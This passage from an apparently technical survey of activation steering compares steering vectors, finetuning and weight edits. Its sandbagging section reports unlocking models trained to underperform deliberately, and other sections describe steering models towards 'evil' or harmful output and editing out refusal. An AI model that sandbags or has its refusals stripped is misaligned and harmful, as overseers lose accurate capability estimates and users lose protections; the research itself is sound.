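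Some methods read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. The results can depend heavily on which token they read, even among formatting tokens that seem interchangeable. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), steering towards moods succeeded about 73% of the time with activations from one such token and 99% with activations from another two places later.

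Using more pairs reduces random error in the direction, but it doesn't remove a confound that all the pairs share. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that if the examples on one side are fixed and the other side consists of $N$ random examples, the variance of the vector falls as $1/N$, so quadrupling $N$ halves the typical error. In practice, people use from about 50 pairs to a few hundred. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that adding examples helped more than choosing pairs that differ as much as possible.

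Whether to use the model's own answers or written examples is less settled. The model's own answers presumably resemble what it will produce with the vector applied. Written examples are easier to match for length and wording, and they don't depend on the model being able to act out the trait. *VSPO* (2026) combines the two by having the small model answer first and a stronger model rewrite each answer in two opposite directions.

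The format used to elicit a trait seems to affect which aspects of it appear more than how strongly it appears. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for "evil" from OLMo-3 using character descriptions, dialogues and stories. These raised the evil score by an average of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points, respectively. Each vector also worked on the other formats, but the three brought out different aspects of the trait.

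The negative examples don't have to show the opposite trait. *BILLY* (2025) compares professional personas with answers given under a neutral prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"), which makes sense when a persona has no obvious opposite. When there are no matched negatives, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) suggests subtracting the average over the whole dataset. This is convenient, but it loses the benefit of matched pairs, where subtraction cancels what the two examples have in common.

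Many methods rescale the vector to length one and multiply it by the typical size of the activations at that layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do this because activation sizes change considerably during training, so a vector of fixed length could have a negligible effect on one copy of a model and an overwhelming effect on another. But the unscaled difference has a natural meaning, because adding it moves the average negative example exactly to the average positive one.

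### Principal components, classifiers and sparse autoencoders

Im and Li give a mathematical argument for using the mean. Suppose one wants a single vector $v$ that moves each negative activation $h_-$ as close as possible to its positive partner $h_+$. The average squared miss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2,$$

is smallest when $v$ is the average of $h_+ - h_-$. This holds for any set of pairs, including badly confounded ones. The proof also concerns distances between activations, and a vector that minimises those need not be the best at changing what the model writes.

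The main alternative without any training is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. It can miss the behaviour when applied directly to the differences within pairs. The matched pairs above have differences $(2, 0, -1)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$, which vary only in the third coordinate, length, so the analysis returns $(0, 0, 1)$ and misses bluntness completely. One variant in the software package *EasySteer* (2025) avoids this by measuring both members of each pair from their midpoint. The two points in each pair then lie on opposite sides of zero, and the direction of greatest variation is $(1, 0, 0)$. The sign is still arbitrary, so EasySteer flips the vector if it points towards the negative examples.

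Im and Li compared the mean difference with principal components of the raw differences on seven behaviours. The mean did better every time on multiple-choice questions. For refusal, the model gave the wanted answer an average probability of 88% with the mean and 64% with principal components. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two methods differed much less in effect, even when their vectors pointed in very different directions. That could mean many directions work equally well, or that neither vector had much effect.

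One can also train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart and use its weights as the direction. This uses gradient descent on the classifier but needs no gradients through the language model. In Im and Li's tests on open-ended questions, the mean was best for four behaviours and the classifier for three. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, classifiers that separated the groups very accurately still steered less well than the mean. A classifier can separate the groups using a feature that has little influence on what the model does next.

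A sparse autoencoder involves far more training. It is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the residual stream, and most coefficients $f_i$ are zero for any given text. If one entry corresponds to bluntness, its $d_i$ can serve as the steering vector. Otherwise, one can combine several. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests image models, trains a classifier on the coefficients and uses the dictionary to convert the classifier's weights back into a direction. The dictionary makes this a grade two method, and its benefit is doubtful because *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) reported that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

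| Method | Examples needed | Training of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Two groups, preferably matched pairs | None |
| Principal components of differences | Matched pairs | None |
| Contrastive covariance (Xenos and colleagues) | The target concept and several others | None |
| Linear classifier | Two labelled groups | A small classifier on recorded activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few, to choose the dictionary entry | A large dictionary, reusable for many behaviours |

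This table does not include vectors fitted directly to make the model more likely to produce the wanted answers. *SYNC* (2026) offers such a vector as an option alongside the difference in means, but fitting it requires a separate training pass for every persona.

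## Adding the direction while the model runs

The simplest way to use a steering vector $v$ is to add it to the residual stream $h$ after some layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Every later layer then works from the changed residual stream. Most methods repeat the addition at every token, though some change only the last one. The prompt tokens may matter most. On six tasks, LoRA adapters kept 83% of their gain when they were switched on only while the model read the input, and 12% when they were switched on only while it wrote its answer (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*).

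### Removing, setting and steering under a condition

To suppress a behaviour, one can add the vector with a negative strength or remove the stream's component along it. With $u$ for the vector scaled to length one, removal is

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

the same formula that cleaned the confounded vector earlier, now applied to activations. One can also set the component to a chosen value $t$:

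$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u + t\,u.$$

Take the two tax answers from the matched pairs and the bluntness vector $v = (2, 0, 0)$, so that $u = (1, 0, 0)$:

| Activation | Add $v$ | Remove | Set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, (1, 4, 3) | (3, 4, 3) | (0, 4, 3) | (3, 4, 3) |
| Blunt, (3, 4, 4) | (5, 4, 4) | (0, 4, 4) | (3, 4, 4) |

Adding the direction raises the already blunt answer to 5, higher than any of the examples, while setting the value leaves that answer unchanged. Removing the direction takes both answers to 0, below even the polite answer's original value. Zero is not necessarily neutral, and this matters in practice.

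All of these operations act on every input. If a model should refuse only questions about drug doses, a refusal vector that is always on would ruin it for everything else. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) solves this with a second vector, $c$, which represents the situation in which to steer:

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h_c, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

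Here $h_c$ is the stream at the layer where the software checks the condition, and $\theta$ is a threshold. A code example in that paper checks the condition at layer 9 and steers at layers 10 to 15. Its threshold is only 0.031, so a faint similarity to $c$ meets the condition. According to *GAPS* (2026), later methods scale the push with the output of a small trained classifier, and the *GAPS* method decides separately for each number in the stream at each step of the answer.

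### Choosing the strength

Adding the direction too weakly has no visible effect, and adding it too strongly ruins the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out why for difference-in-means vectors in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They used a simplified setting in which every concept is a separate set of words and the model has learned its training data perfectly.

As the strength $\alpha$ rises, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The error on ordinary text grows roughly with $\alpha^2$ near zero, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the added error. There is often a range of intermediate strengths where the concept is clearly present and the text still reads well. The error result follows partly from assuming that the original model is a perfect predictor, since any change would then make it worse. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues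 also measured eleven language models on a million tokens of web text and found the same U-shaped error curve around zero.

At very high strengths, the prompt stops affecting the model's output. A transformer rescales the final stream to a standard size before predicting the next token. Earlier layers also rescale their inputs, which keeps their contributions bounded. Once $\alpha v$ is far larger than everything else in the stream, the rescaled stream is almost entirely $v$, so the same few next words are likely for every prompt. With the "joy" direction at a strength of 200, the most likely words included "happiness" and "ecstatic".

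*Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes a more general explanation, that training leaves activations in a limited region and later layers process them less reliably the further steering pushes them out of it. The paper assumes this decline rather than deriving it, though it fits test results. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model towards harmful behaviour. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was harmful. The number of coherent answers fell to 63 at strength 3 and to four at strength 5.

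A strength that works for one model is a poor guide to what will work for another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried strengths from 500 to 5,000 on a Gemma model but 50 to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations at the chosen layer are smaller.

In practice, people choose the strength by searching. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the text hasn't visibly broken down, then looking below it for the strength that gives the most of the concept within a fixed limit on damage. *Steer Like the LLM* automates the search for a target coherence. It runs a binary search between 0 and 10, raising the strength if the answers are more coherent than required and lowering it if they are less. This takes forward passes and a judge, but no gradients. *Playing Devil's Advocate* splits its questions in half to keep the final test separate from the search.

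Using one strength for all prompts is still a compromise. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, the best strength differs from prompt to prompt, and a vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs.

### AxBench and the reply to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering with finetuning. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a published list of labels for sparse autoencoder entries. The task was to make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights include each concept in their answers to unrelated instructions. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it.

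A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer to the instruction that includes the concept only weakly gets $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

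| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full finetuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction per concept) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear classifier | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Plain trained steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 |

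The scores are averages over two layers per model. An unedited model would rarely mention the concept, so it should score near zero. If so, the difference in means recovered about 39% of LoRA's gain. This method was tried at 14 strengths, whereas LoRA had no such setting, so the comparison probably favors steering in this respect.

The data may have limited how well the difference in means steered, though. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ones without it, in answer to different instructions. Subtracting the averages therefore also captures the difference between the two models' writing styles, a confound that matched pairs would have avoided. The same vectors detected concepts very well (0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but so did the linear classifiers (0.940), which hardly steered at all.

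Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders because the dictionary entries had poor labels, which a language model had written. They instead ran posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, through Gemma-2-9B and looked for entries that were active on posts with a particular user-chosen tag, such as "baseball". They discarded rare tags and entries with little direct influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer, they fixed the coefficient of one entry at a high value and did not change the part of the activation that the dictionary can't reproduce.

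On several forums, the average score came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but remained below the score for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each entry, as did Wu and colleagues, so the improvement more likely came from better labels and better-chosen entries.

This is good evidence that some dictionary entries steer well, but weaker evidence that the method rivals finetuning. Jørgensen and Hansen picked the 50 best matches from a dictionary of 131,000 entries, whereas a developer usually starts with a behaviour and has to hope a good entry for it exists. They also didn't train LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled" damage and doubt its value in products.

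### Unlocking models trained to underperform

Steering came much closer to matching finetuning on models with an ability hidden by sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. To study sandbagging, researchers often train a LoRA adapter so that the model answers correctly only when the prompt contains a password. An earlier benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) had found that finetuning restores the hidden ability but adding a steering vector doesn't.

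Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used the setting operation instead of addition in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They recorded the model's activations on about 40 questions with and without the password, and used the difference in means at each layer as that layer's direction. They set $t$ to the average component along that direction when the model answered honestly. They then added layers one at a time, up to five, each time choosing the layer that brought the model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones. They applied the change at every token.

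Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, adding the direction recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. Finetuning recovered 90% to 103%, and removing the component recovered 6% to 101%.

One small Qwen model shows why removing the direction works so inconsistently. The model's component along the direction was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. When Le and colleagues moved the component from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way and then jumped. Removal sets the component to zero, which is only 29% of the way, so accuracy stays low. Removal works in models whose unlocked value happens to be near zero.

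The choice of layers mattered too. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, changing the five selected layers recovered 100% of the gap, while changing five random layers recovered 74%. Changing the whole range of about 23 layers recovered only 45%, presumably because so many edits distort the stream.

The method needs recordings of the same model behaving honestly. In these tests the recordings were made using the password, but anyone who has the password can unlock the model by typing it. The method makes more sense for an auditor who has a few honest answers on a harmless subject. Five pairs were enough, and a direction from school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about hazardous biology. When the direction was estimated on the harmless subject using gradients instead of the password, recovery on the dangerous subject fell to about 28%. A direction taken from a model prompted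 to underperform recovered about 0% on a password-locked model.

The method also failed against a defence called circuit-breaking, which trains the model to divert its activations whenever the password is missing. Le and colleagues tested a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. The method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when only the answer letter was scored, but much of the generated text was incoherent and the real recovery was 35%. On their own version of the defence, finetuning also recovered no more than 19%.

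Password locks are about the easiest target for a steering method, because the unlocked state already exists in the model, a person can switch it on and record it, and the lock behaves like a single switch. Locks trained by reinforcement learning without a password were equally easy to open on multiple-choice questions. But of four models trained this way to underperform in free-form answers, three could not be unlocked without spoiling the text. Nobody has yet shown that sandbagging that arises by itself would have the convenient structure of a password lock.

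### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues needed far more help to reach the 76% recovery on models trained by reinforcement learning. They first sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Then they fed the reasoning model's solutions to the base model and noted where the two models would have chosen different next tokens. At those points, they used gradient descent to fit one vector per type and a small network that sets each vector's strength, so that the base model would predict the reasoning model's next token.

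During the test, whenever the reasoning model disagreed with the base model about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. This happened at only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning.

The controls suggest that the improvement depends on adding the right vector, and not mainly on the hint that each well-timed intervention gives about where the base model is about to depart from the better model. On two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. With random vectors at the same moments, the model did worse than with no steering, and with the right vectors in the wrong situations it recovered 20% to 28%. Steering at random moments recovered nothing in the smaller pair and 28% in the larger. The base model can evidently carry out the reasoning steps, but the method doesn't avoid training a reasoning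 model, because it uses a finished one at every step.

Training the vectors directly removes that requirement. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) inserted vectors into a base model and trained only those vectors with reinforcement learning. This reproduced much of the improvement from full finetuning. The vector at the last layer mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "To" or "Step", so some of the apparent gain in reasoning may come from learning how to begin an answer.

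### What a vector can do and whether anyone can find it

Steering might fall short of finetuning because no change to the activations would produce the wanted behaviour, or because comparing activations doesn't find a change that would. Fitting a change by gradient descent helps to tell these cases apart.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, trained a small adapter after every layer:

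$$h \leftarrow h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

$W_1$ reduces the stream to eight numbers, $W_2$ expands them again, and $\phi$ is an optional nonlinear function. Adila and colleagues place the adapter after the whole layer because the MLP's output is only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output, so a change to the MLP alone misses the rest. On average across six tests of reasoning and mathematics, four models with these adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full finetuning. The adapters have about 0.04% as many trained parameters as the model has weights. They tuned the learning rate for each configuration, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than most. LoRA did worse than the adapters on the two smallest models but 1.7 points better on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model.

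This adapter is more flexible than a steering vector because what it adds depends on $h$. With one fixed vector per layer instead, the average gap to full finetuning grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points. On one test involving long nested lists of operations, the gap for the Qwen model was 11.8 points.

Gröger and colleagues found no such gap. They trained one fixed vector per layer on 17 tasks and 18 models and reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unedited models. Full finetuning reached only 71.8%, which suggests that their training settings didn't suit it. Their tasks are also mostly classification and question answering with fixed options, where part of the gain may come from learning how to answer. The mathematics and long lists in Adila and colleagues' tests seem harder to handle with a fixed vector.

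Weight and activation changes also differ in what they can compute. Adila and colleagues explain this with a layer that adds an MLP's output $F(x)$ to its input $x$. Suppose $x$ is a single number and $F(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer then outputs $2x$ when $x$ is positive and $x$ otherwise.

| Change | Positive input | Negative input |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2x$ | $x$ |
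| Multiply the MLP's last matrix by $a$ | $(1 + a)x$ | $x$ |
| Multiply the layer's output by $b$ | $2bx$ | $bx$ |
| Add a fixed number $k$ | $2x + k$ | $x + k$ |

If the goal is to output $3x$ for positive inputs and leave negative ones unchanged, the weight change achieves it with $a = 2$, and no value of $b$ or $k$ does. If the goal is to double the output everywhere, only $b = 2$ works. A real network has many layers and can often reach the same result in another way, which is presumably why the measured gaps are small. Adila and colleagues also trained both kinds of change together, forcing them to act in different directions. This sometimes beat full finetuning, but on several tests LoRA alone did as well or better.

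A fixed vector falls short of finetuning when the model lacks the underlying ability. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors on copies of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while fixed vectors could do so for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods were about equal. Vectors have a related limit in image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, trained vectors imitated the effects of reinforcement learning as well as a LoRA of the same size. But when supervised finetuning had taught the generator the faces of six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain, less than the LoRA did.

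For abilities the model already has, finding the vector is the bigger problem. Gröger and colleagues tested their trained vectors on nine behaviours against the best of three kinds of vector computed from activations, including the difference in means. Trained vectors scored 0.68 for showing the behaviour, and computed ones scored 0.17. The gap was smallest for traits such as answering in a given language or persona (0.45 against 0.20) and largest for simple operations on the input, such as returning its last word (0.87 against 0.10). On AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, the trained vectors scored 0.87 and the difference in means 0.21. Wu and colleagues' plain trained vector had scored close to zero on the same benchmark, so gradient training also needs a good training method.

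Gröger and colleagues also measured how precise a vector has to be. They could rotate a trained vector by 34 degrees and keep 90% of its effect, or by 50 degrees and keep half. When they rotated it towards the vector for a different trait, it lost half its effect after 26 degrees. The confounded bluntness vector from the example with short and long answers, $(2, 0, -4)$, is 63 degrees from pure bluntness. A difference in means with a moderate confound could easily miss every good vector, even though good vectors don't always lie close together, as the two fits for the image generators showed.

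## Writing a behaviour into the weights

A change written into the weights needs no special software at run time, unlike a steering vector. The edited model sometimes computes exactly what the steered model would, but some weight edits behave quite differently.

### When a weight edit and steering are identical

The easiest case is a constant vector. The last step of an MLP computes $Wx + b$, so adding $\alpha v$ to its output at every token is the same as replacing the bias $b$ with $b + \alpha v$. *Why Steering Works* treats steering as a bias change for this reason. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) states that the weights cannot absorb a constant offset. That is true of the matrix $W$, since no change to $W$ adds the same vector to the output for every $x$. Llama models have no bias there, so a developer would have to add one.

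Removing a direction needs no bias. With $u$ for the direction scaled to length one, removal turns a module's output $Wx$ into $Wx - u(u \cdot Wx)$. The same result comes from changing the matrix to

$$W' = (I - uu^\top)W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $I - uu^\top$ is a projection. Take the matrix from the two-number example at the start and remove the second coordinate, $u = (0, 1)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

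For $x = (1, 2)$ the output changes from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$.

Editing one matrix stops only one module from writing along $u$. Matching steering that removes the direction at every layer requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream, including the table that holds each token's starting vector. Glass and colleagues did this to remove refusal from three Llama models, and used a partial version with a separate strength for each layer on two others. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%, though ordinary finetuning afterwards can bring refusals back.

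Changing the sign gives $W' = W + a\,uu^\top W$, which multiplies what the module writes along $u$ by $1 + a$. When $u$ was a direction for brevity, this cut the average length of the five models' short summaries from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. Unlike a steering vector, this edit can't produce a feature that is absent, because it only scales what the module already writes.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the general rule. A linear layer can absorb any change that turns its output $y$ into $My + c$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix and $c$ a fixed vector. The new weights are

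$$W_{\text{new}} = MW, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = Mb + c.$$

Setting the component along $u$ to a chosen value $t$ fits this rule, with $M = I - uu^\top$ and $c = tu$. Steering that switches on above a threshold doesn't fit, because no single $M$ and $c$ can describe both the on and off states.

Some steering that adapts to the input can still be written into the weights. Zhu and Khalili train a classifier whose score is a quadratic function of the activation, then push each activation in the direction that raises its score fastest. That direction is a linear function of the activation, so a weight edit can apply the push. They prove that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic has this property. In their tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, the method matched or beat steering with a constant vector, and the edited model needed no extra computation at run time.

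### Edits that act more strongly on some inputs

A rank-one edit $\Delta W = u k^\top$ adds $(k \cdot x)\,u$ to the module's output for input $x$, so its strength can be zero or negative for some inputs. If $\mu$ is the average input, the edit adds $(k \cdot \mu)\,u$ on average. The edit is therefore the same as a constant steering vector $(k \cdot \mu)\,u$ plus a part that varies with the input and averages to zero.

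The varying part is useful if $k \cdot x$ is large where the model's output needs correcting and small elsewhere. *HeadEdit* (2026) relies on this. It corrects the output through a fixed low-rank projection, and the size of the correction depends on the input without a separate switch. In four of six settings, scores on two hard mathematics and science tests stayed within 1.1% of the unedited model's.

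Edits inside a module are harder to match with steering. Adila and colleagues compared small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to its activations. Steering the MLP's input has an effect similar in form to changing its first matrices, but includes no equivalent of changing the last matrix. Steering the output can supply that missing effect.

Moving a change into the weights doesn't remove the trade-off between the behaviour and the quality of the text. *Why Steering Works* varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes, and found similar curves for all three.

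### Training-free task vectors

To turn a steering vector into a rank-one edit, one needs to choose the row $k$. Perin and colleagues derive it from the matrix they are editing. They call the result a training-free task vector (TFTV), because one can add and subtract it like an ordinary task vector, without finetuning a model first. For one matrix $W$, the method is:

1. Compute a steering vector from the module's outputs on contrasting answers, and scale it to length one. This is $u$.
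2. Average the module's inputs over the same data. This is $\mu$.
3. Break $W$ into its singular value decomposition, $W = \sigma_1 p_1 q_1^\top + \dots + \sigma_r p_r q_r^\top$. Each term takes the part of the input along $q_i$, multiplies it by the gain $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $p_i$. The $q_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the $p_i$.
4. Form the row and the edit,

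$$k = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \operatorname{sign}(\mu \cdot q_i)\,\sigma_i q_i, \qquad T = u k^\top,$$

and replace $W$ with $W + \alpha T$.

The edit responds to the same input directions as $W$, with the same gains, but maps them all to $u$. Flipping the signs of both $p_i$ and $q_i$ leaves $W$ unchanged, so the decomposition doesn't determine these signs. Without the sign correction, some terms could push the average input away from the trait.

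Perin and colleagues prove three properties of the edit.

**Its size equals that of $W$.** They measure size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For a rank-one matrix this is the length of the column times the length of the row. Here $u$ has length one and the $q_i$ are perpendicular, so

$$\lVert T \rVert = \lVert u \rVert\,\lVert k \rVert = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2} = \lVert W \rVert.$$

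A strength of $\alpha = 0.04$ therefore means a change 4% as large as the matrix, in every layer.

**It moves the average input towards the trait.** Multiplying out gives

$$T\mu = (k \cdot \mu)\,u = c\,u, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,\lvert \mu \cdot q_i \rvert.$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the push can't point away from $u$. The main text claims that $c$ is always positive, but the proof shows only that $c \geq 0$. It is zero when $W\mu = 0$, which is unlikely in practice.

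**Edits for different traits add up.** The row $k$ depends on $W$ and $\mu$ but not on the trait, so for two directions $u_1$ and $u_2$,

$$\beta\,u_1 k^\top + \gamma\,u_2 k^\top = (\beta u_1 + \gamma u_2)\,k^\top.$$

This property holds exactly only if the traits share the same $\mu$. Perin and colleagues estimate $\mu$ separately for each trait, so the property holds approximately.

For a small example, take

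$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = (1, -1), \qquad u = (0, 1).$$

The input directions are $q_1 = (1, 0)$ and $q_2 = (0, 1)$, with gains 2 and 1. The average input is positive along the first and negative along the second, so $k = (2, -1)$ and

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

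Both $W$ and $T$ have size $\sqrt{5}$. At full strength ($\alpha = 1$), the edit adds $(0, 3)$ to the output for the average input. A steering vector of $(0, 3)$ would do the same there, but not for other inputs:

| Input | Edit adds | Steering vector adds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), the average input | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (−1, 1), the opposite input | (0, −3) | (0, 3) |

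The opposite input gets an equally strong push away from the trait. The average push over all inputs is still $(0, 3)$, but the push on any one input can differ from that average. Perin and colleagues don't report how often real inputs get a push in the wrong direction.

The formula for $c$ also shows why small strengths are enough. The push $c$ is at least as long as $W\mu$, the module's output for its average input, and at most $\sqrt{r}$ times as long. The attention output matrices of an 8-billion-weight Llama model have rank up to 4,096, so $c$ can be up to 64 times as long as $W\mu$. At $\alpha = 0.04$, a 4% change to the weights could therefore add a vector up to about 2.6 times as long as $W\mu$ to the activations.

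### Results against steering and finetuning

Perin and colleagues edited the attention output matrices in 6 to 17 consecutive layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with strengths of 0.03 to 0.05. They compared the edit with steering at one layer, with Steer2Edit (another way of turning steering vectors into weight edits) and with two methods that need finetuning. One was an ordinary task vector, the other contrastive weight steering, the two-copy method described earlier. The scores for each trait run from 0 to 100:

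| Model and trait | Base | Steering | Steer2Edit | TFTV | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.00 | 14.06 | 26.69 | 63.26 | 95.62 | 90.67 |
| Llama, hallucinating | 17.03 | 61.51 | 89.25 | 98.55 | 94.54 | 99.09 |
| Llama, sycophantic | 3.60 | 63.86 | 81.44 | 94.64 | 89.55 | 87.13 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.00 | 8.58 | 5.04 | 61.96 | 74.45 | 65.64 |
| Qwen, hallucinating | 11.46 | 88.96 | 94.23 | 99.80 | 73.98 | 99.96 |
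| Qwen, sycophantic | 4.35 | 90.46 | 50.39 | 89.78 | 60.13 | 91.02 |

Against the task vector, the recovered fraction for the evil Llama is

$$R = \frac{63.26 - 0}{95.62 - 0} = 0.66,$$

and for the hallucinating one it is

$$R = \frac{98.55 - 17.03}{94.54 - 17.03} = 1.05.$$

The figure is 1.06 for the sycophantic Llama, 0.83 for the evil Qwen and 1.41 for the hallucinating Qwen. The last figure, like the 1.53 calculated earlier for the sycophantic Qwen, is high mainly because the finetuned model was weak. The hallucinating Qwen's figure falls to 1.00 when the comparison is with contrastive weight steering instead.

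The side effects on Llama's general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and coherence change the picture for both traits:

| Method | Evil: MMLU | Evil: GSM8K | Hallucinating: MMLU | Hallucinating: GSM8K | Hallucinating: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.26 | 77.10 | 68.26 | 77.10 | 90.50 |
| Steering | 67.29 | 75.82 | 67.41 | 73.09 | 78.09 |
| Steer2Edit | 63.48 | 74.91 | 63.99 | 76.27 | 86.55 |
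| TFTV | 68.27 | 76.42 | 68.11 | 73.39 | 73.90 |
| Task vector | 65.21 | 59.97 | 65.75 | 76.42 | 89.40 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 67.75 | 74.45 | 63.26 | 36.09 | 80.76 |

For "evil", the edit recovered two thirds of the task vector's gain and almost entirely avoided the 17-point loss in mathematics that the task vector caused. For "hallucinating", the edit scored 4 points higher than the task vector on the trait, but its answers were over 15 points less coherent. A developer who needed coherence above 80 would have to weaken the edit, and might well then recover less than the task vector's full gain.

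The comparison in the table favours the edit because steering changed only one layer. Perin and colleagues therefore ran a second test with both methods at layer 16 over a range of strengths. They added the steering vector either after the whole layer or at the attention output, where the edit acts. The edit still lowered MMLU scores less for a given trait score. They conclude that the advantage comes from encoding the change in the weights. If so, the advantage must come from the part of the edit whose effect varies with the input, because changing a bias also encodes the change in the weights but has exactly the same effect as steering. However, MMLU often fails to detect incoherent text, so a comparison at equal coherence would be more convincing.

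The edits worked even better when subtracted to suppress a trait. Prompts telling Llama to be evil produced a trait score of 95.42. Subtracting the edit lowered it to 0.49, compared with 58.67 for steering and 8.59 for subtracting the task vector. Subtracting the edits for all three traits together left every trait score below 2 and raised GSM8K slightly to 79.15, while subtracting three task vectors left hallucination at 44.71 and lowered GSM8K to 32.90. However, the combined edit also lowered Llama's coherence on the sycophancy questions from 89 to 61 and Qwen's GSM8K score from 78.54 to 69.60.

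The effects were usually in the right direction but often small on tests unlike the data used to build the edits. The hallucination edit raised Llama's trait score from 17 to almost 99, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell only from 37.6% to 35.0%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 28.3% with the same type of edit. The Llama edit may mostly make the model invent details in open-ended answers, without making it much more likely to choose a false statement from a list.

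### Steer2Edit

*Steer2Edit* uses the steering vector to decide which parts of the network to change. It treats each attention head's output matrix as a separate component, and does the same with each MLP neuron's column in the last MLP matrix. Each component $W_i$ gets its own rank-one edit,

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,u k_i^\top, \qquad k_i = \frac{W_i^\top u}{\lVert W_i^\top u \rVert},$$

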